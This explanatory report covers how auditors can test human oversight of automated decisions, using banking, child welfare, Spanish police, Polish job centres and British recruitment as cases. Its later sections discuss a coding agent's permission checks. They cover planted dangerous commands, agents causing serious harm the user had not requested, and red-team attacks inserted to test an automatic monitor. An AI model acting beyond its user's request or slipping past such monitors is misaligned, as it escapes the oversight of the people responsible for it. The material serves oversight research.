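Auditors check separately whether a control is well designed and whether it works in operation. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, all of the consulting firm Protiviti, apply this distinction to AI in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*. They would treat a missing explanation function as a design deficiency. To find out what happened over a period of time, they would look at logs of the system's decisions, people's interventions, and updates to the model or data.

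It helps to divide the evidence a little further, because an organisation can complete a test and get a bad result:

| Subject | Written policy | Completed test | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | The reasons in a letter must determine the decision | A report on 300 random refusals, dated after the last model update | How many of the 300 letters gave false reasons |
| Reviewers | Staff must read every file | A trial with planted errors | Hit and false alarm rates, with the number of files |
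| Overrides | Only an authorised person may change an override | Trial overrides, traced to the ledger and the letter | The share of last year's overrides that reached the ledger and stayed there |
| Updates | Staff repeat the tests after every update | A list of updates, with the date of each retest | What got better and what got worse |

Damen and colleagues suggest that auditors can add an explanation tool themselves if a system lacks one. This could help auditors find faults in the model, but it would provide no evidence about the reviewers, who never saw those explanations. Their worked example also shows why auditors should check the model's accuracy first. Damen and colleagues trained a credit model on a public dataset and tested it on 200 loans. Of the 59 loans it classed as bad, 38 were good. The model was right 74% of the time, but calling every loan good would have been right 82.5%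 of the time. Most of this model's refusals would be wrong even if the explanations of them were perfectly faithful.

### What the records should hold

For each decision, the bank should keep a record like this invented one:

- *Output:* risk 0.80, refuse, model version 3.2, 14:02
- *Inputs:* missed payments, high debt and short employment, with the customer record behind each
- *Explanation on the screen:* "missed payments and high debt"
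- *Review:* reviewer 12 opened the file at 15:10:05, did not open the bank statements, and saved at 15:10:09
- *Final decision:* refuse, no comment
- *Effect:* ledger entry "refused," letter sent at 17:00
- *Later events:* the applicant complained, and the bank found that the missed payments belonged to another customer

The reviewer had the file open for four seconds, which nobody could have learned from a policy or training certificate. The bank should store the explanation exactly as she saw it, because newer software might produce different reasons for the same file. Four seconds is too short to read a file, but a long review time doesn't prove that she read it, since she may have been at lunch. Reviewers who know that the bank is timing them can also leave files open while they do something else.

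A draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, covers part of this. CEN and CENELEC submitted it for comment in May 2026, and it belongs to the same series as their draft on human oversight. It requires that a system be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. An event is a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. So if a reviewer's approval should have reached the ledger and didn't, that counts as an event.

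Under the draft, logs must help people identify when the system could present a risk or may have changed substantially, and must support monitoring both after the sale and by the deployer. The provider decides how much traceability the system needs, depending on the hazards. If a harm would be irreversible, the logs must last long enough for someone to identify it and trace its origin. That could be much longer than the six months in the AI Act, since an applicant might not discover for two years that the bank used somebody else's record. A wrongful refusal could fall under the draft's definition of harm, which includes interference with fundamental rights even if the person is unaware of it.

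Traceability in the draft mainly concerns the system. It means that an authority or the provider can use the logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning and verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. A log might allow this without recording how long the reviewer spent on a file. The only heading that names the people who review outputs is in the clause on remote biometric identification, although the clause on helping deployers to monitor a system could require something similar for loans. Publication is not due until May 2027, so for now a bank should use its contract with the provider to require logging of review times and final decisions.

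### Why an override rate cannot be read alone

Suppose three banks each decide 10,000 applications, and the reviewers at each bank override 500 of them, or 5%:

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the model | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Wrong decisions overridden | 450 | 450 | 25 |
| Right decisions overridden | 50 | 50 | 475 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 100 | 1,600 | 950 |

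Reviewers at Bank A removed most of the errors. At Bank B, they missed more than three-quarters of the errors there. At Bank C, they picked files no more accurately than chance and nearly doubled the number of wrong decisions.

An auditor has to re-examine files to tell the banks apart. In a sample of overrides, she would find about 90% justified at Banks A and B but only 5% at Bank C. She also needs a random sample of the decisions that reviewers let stand. Among 300 of those, she would expect about 2 errors at Bank A, 49 at Bank B and 15 at Bank C.

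Repayment records are a poor substitute for this work. When a reviewer overrides a refusal, the bank lends the money and eventually learns whether the applicant repays it. If she lets the refusal stand, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Repayment records can therefore show which overrides led to unpaid loans, but not which refusals should have been overturned.

An average can also hide differences between reviewers. If one overrides 1% of her files and another 9%, an applicant's chances may depend on who reviews her file. The comparison is fair only if the bank assigns files at random, because a specialist in difficult cases should override more often. The auditor should then split the figures by group, where the law allows the bank to hold that data, and by whether the override changed a refusal to an approval or the reverse. Reviewers might overturn 8% of men's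 refusals and 4% of women's, and the overall rate could still look normal.

American bank supervisors have long treated overrides as evidence about the model as well as the staff. In SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to document and analyse overrides. They said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, often meant the model needed revision. They also told banks to have people independent of the developers validate each model, to keep monitoring it, and to compare its predictions with what happened. Supervisors can revise or replace the guidance, so a bank should check which version applies. Banks rarely publish their validation reports, so outsiders know little about how well loan officers use their power to override.

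### Screeners who saw the wrong score

A software fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some of the strongest field evidence that people can catch a model's errors. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of possible neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that showed a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool also flagged the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home as mandatory investigations, which workers could skip only with a supervisor's approval. Faulty database queries caused the tool to wrongly count some inputs as 0, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

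De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their data contained 27,575 records, one for each child in 11,802 cases. Workers overrode the flag, by not investigating, in 34% of all flagged cases and 43% of those that should not have been flagged.

Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. After investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This suggests the workers had noticed real problems.

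In this study, "wrong" means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model would have produced with the correct inputs. Even that score could have been inaccurate for a given family. Workers resisted the tool to some extent, but they still went along with most of the wrong flags.

Workers investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the county introduced the tool, probably because they didn't have the staff to investigate more. But which cases they investigated changed, and the totals alone would not have shown this. They investigated 58% of the cases in the mandatory range before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards.

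The tool gave no explanations, but workers could hear the call and consult the county's records, which still contained the correct information behind the miscalculated inputs. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, although a study of past records cannot separate the causes. They add that an explanation might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from looking at the original data. New staff who have never worked without a score may not do as well. A bank could at least give its reviewers easy access to the bank statements.

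### Police in Spain and job centres in Poland

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner or former partner will attack again. Officers are trained to overrule its score when the evidence warrants it, but they accept the score about 95% of the time, according to officials quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

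AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the 95% figure to a study from 2014, so it may not describe what officers do now. The same figure appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit done without the ministry's cooperation. If these publications all repeat one study, their agreement is weak confirmation. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the score in 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked.

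The outcomes are more disturbing than the override rate. In a judicial review of 98 homicides, VioGén had rated 55 of the murdered women as being at negligible or low risk. Low scores can therefore be fatally wrong, but the review doesn't show how many of them an attentive officer could have corrected, because it covered only cases that ended in a death. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 14% of women with a low score and 8% with a negligible one reported further harm. An auditor would want the same figures for women whose scores officers had raised, and the evidence available to officers in both groups. The auditor might also ask the women, because Eticas reports that only 35% of them knew their score, and the rest could hardly tell the police that it was wrong.

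In Poland, a computer-based interview sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that the profiles contained 2%, 65% and 33% of these people, and that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the unemployed could not challenge the result or demand that a person intervene. Under such rules, a low rate of changes would reveal little about the clerks' judgement, so an auditor needs to read the rules for overriding before interpreting the rate.

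### Recruitment tools in Britain

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, has examined the companies that make AI recruitment tools and the employers that use them. For *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), ICO staff audited developers and providers, with the companies' consent, between August 2023 and May 2024. The auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed technical and compliance staff. The companies had designed their tools to support human recruiters, not to make decisions.

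Human review was often less organised than this suggests. Reviewers were trained in what to check and how to record problems if review was a formal stage, but informal reviewers typically had no training and did not review consistently or thoroughly. One company relied on recruiters to report unsuitable suggestions but had not made this clear to them or given them a way to do it. Another had not reviewed its risk assessments since 2019, although it had made several significant changes to its tool. Some providers did much better, checking a random sample of grades as well as grades that recruiters had changed. This is close to what an auditor would need to tell Banks A, B and C apart.

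The auditors made 296 recommendations. Companies accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the other 3%. These percentages show only what companies agreed to do. The ICO followed up with companies that still had significant risks, but it does not report what percentage of the recommendations worked.

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) then looked at employers, more than 30 of which spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. Evidence in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* indicated that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers concentrated on the highest-scoring candidates and were unlikely to read the answers of those with low scores.

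The ICO illustrates this with a manager who was trained to review every candidate. She reads the "green" applications, looks at some "amber" ones, and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the red candidates have received a solely automated decision, even though she rejected them herself.

An auditor could detect this from the log by splitting the review times by the system's output. If managers spent a median of three minutes on green candidates and four seconds on red ones, the overall average might still seem acceptable. At the bank, she would compare the time spent on refusals with the time spent on approvals.

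The ICO says its 2026 findings come from voluntary engagement with employers, not an audit, and it doesn't say what share of employers or candidates the problem affected. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also differ from those who don't. As a rough indication of scale, the ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

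Employers now have two lawful options, according to the ICO. They can meaningfully involve a person in the decision about every candidate, or treat the decisions as automated and apply the legal safeguards. The second may be the better choice for an employer with 10,000 applications and two recruiters. Candidates would at least know they were contesting a computer's decision.

### How users supervise a coding agent

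Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic published its own data on these requests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had an interest in the result, because it used the data to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check.

Users of one agent product approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Neither rate measures how many dangerous actions users catch. Most commands are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and users may reject a plan only because they want something else.

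Anthropic ran a trial in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the vendor was measuring. They refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while an automatic check blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more earlier requests.

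The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. More importantly, Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the automatic check in this trial, and hit rates can be misleading without one. If the testers refused harmless commands 3% of the time, the rate at which real users refuse commands in general, their sensitivity d′ would be about 0.8. This is better than guessing but well below the 1.41 of the reviewers in the bank's example trial.

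Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Unlike the trial, this comparison was not controlled, and people who approve commands by hand may be doing different work.

The approval rate leaves out actions that users never see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. An auditor should first ask how many of an agent's actions a person was asked to approve, and then how many the person approved.

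How often users interrupt an agent is another possible measure. An earlier Anthropic study, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupted in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience. Experienced users may have stopped approving every step and started to step in when something looks wrong, which would be a sensible way to supervise. They may also set harder tasks that go wrong more often. To distinguish these explanations, the log would have to record why the user interrupted and whether the agent had made a mistake.

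### Explanations and standards inside firms

There is less field evidence about explanations than about overrides. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. They found that most explanations in use went to machine learning engineers looking for faults in their own models, rather than to the people the models affected. Krishna and colleagues later interviewed data scientists, who are also technical users, about conflicting explanations. Language models have since made it easy to show an explanation to every reviewer and customer, so the audience has probably widened, but that is no reason to think companies test those explanations more often.

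In the ICO's 2024 audits, AI providers consistently named a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But several had no record of how they had assessed such trade-offs, and others could not show that they had considered them at all. One company had recorded its design decisions but had not always followed them.

Public registers of algorithms have a similar weakness. The British and Dutch governments publish entries in which public bodies describe their systems, including the part people play in decisions. A reader can learn from an entry that an official reviews each case, but would usually need other evidence to learn how long the review takes or how often it corrects an error.

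Little public information exists on how far organisations apply the IEEE and ISO/IEC standards to systems in use. The ICO assessed companies against data protection law and its own guidance. Damen and colleagues recommend comparing a company's practices with ISO/IEC and NIST documents, but demonstrate their methods on a public dataset, not a company's system. The lack of public information may be partly because several of these standards are recent or still in draft. A company can also complete an assessment under IEEE 7001 without publishing it, so a buyer should ask to see the assessment whenever a supplier claims to follow one of these standards.

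### What gets in the way, and what has worked

Secrecy can prevent a check. From 2018, Eticas repeatedly offered the Spanish ministry a free and confidential internal audit of VioGén. The ministry welcomed the idea but took no action, so Eticas resorted to reverse engineering the system in 2021. An outside audit like this can reveal patterns and collect the experiences of the women concerned, but it can't replace police records of who changed which score and why.

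In Poland, the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation, investigated how labour offices profiled unemployed people. It collected statistics from 100 offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and requested details of the profiling under freedom of information law. One of its disputes with the labour ministry went to court. The foundation eventually published the interview questions and scoring rules used in the profiling. Some people then used the rules to game their results, which supports officials' concerns about disclosure, but publication also let people understand why they had received a particular profile. The government later decided to scrap the system, after the state audit office had also become involved. It is unclear how much each of these efforts contributed to that decision.

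The ICO found that some providers had used contracts, usually vague ones, to try to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters who used their tools. A bank in that position would be responsible for checking the system but lack the access to do so. The ICO suggests that providers give customers technical information and evidence of controls for free, because a fee might discourage customers from looking. A bank should secure access to the logs and test reports, and notice of every update, before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power.

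If Spanish officers raise fewer scores when they feel overworked, loan reviewers could also override fewer decisions on busy days. The auditor can check this with records the bank already has, by comparing override rates and review times on days with 100 files and days with 200. If the files were similar and the override rate was clearly lower on busy days, the bank would have a good reason to change the daily target.

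Good records also make checking easier. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not need to run an experiment, because they could compare the scores workers had seen with recalculated ones. They could not reproduce the fault afterwards, so they could not have made this comparison without a record of the displayed scores. The county's openness about the fault also helped, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such faults are common but organisations seldom disclose them.

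Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shows how outside testing can lead to changes in a system and how to test those changes. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that the automatic check had missed. Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

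A bank can do the same when it updates its explanation software. It should run the old and new versions on refusals that the provider has not seen, and ask for separate lists of the letters whose reasons changed from false to true and those whose reasons changed from true to false.
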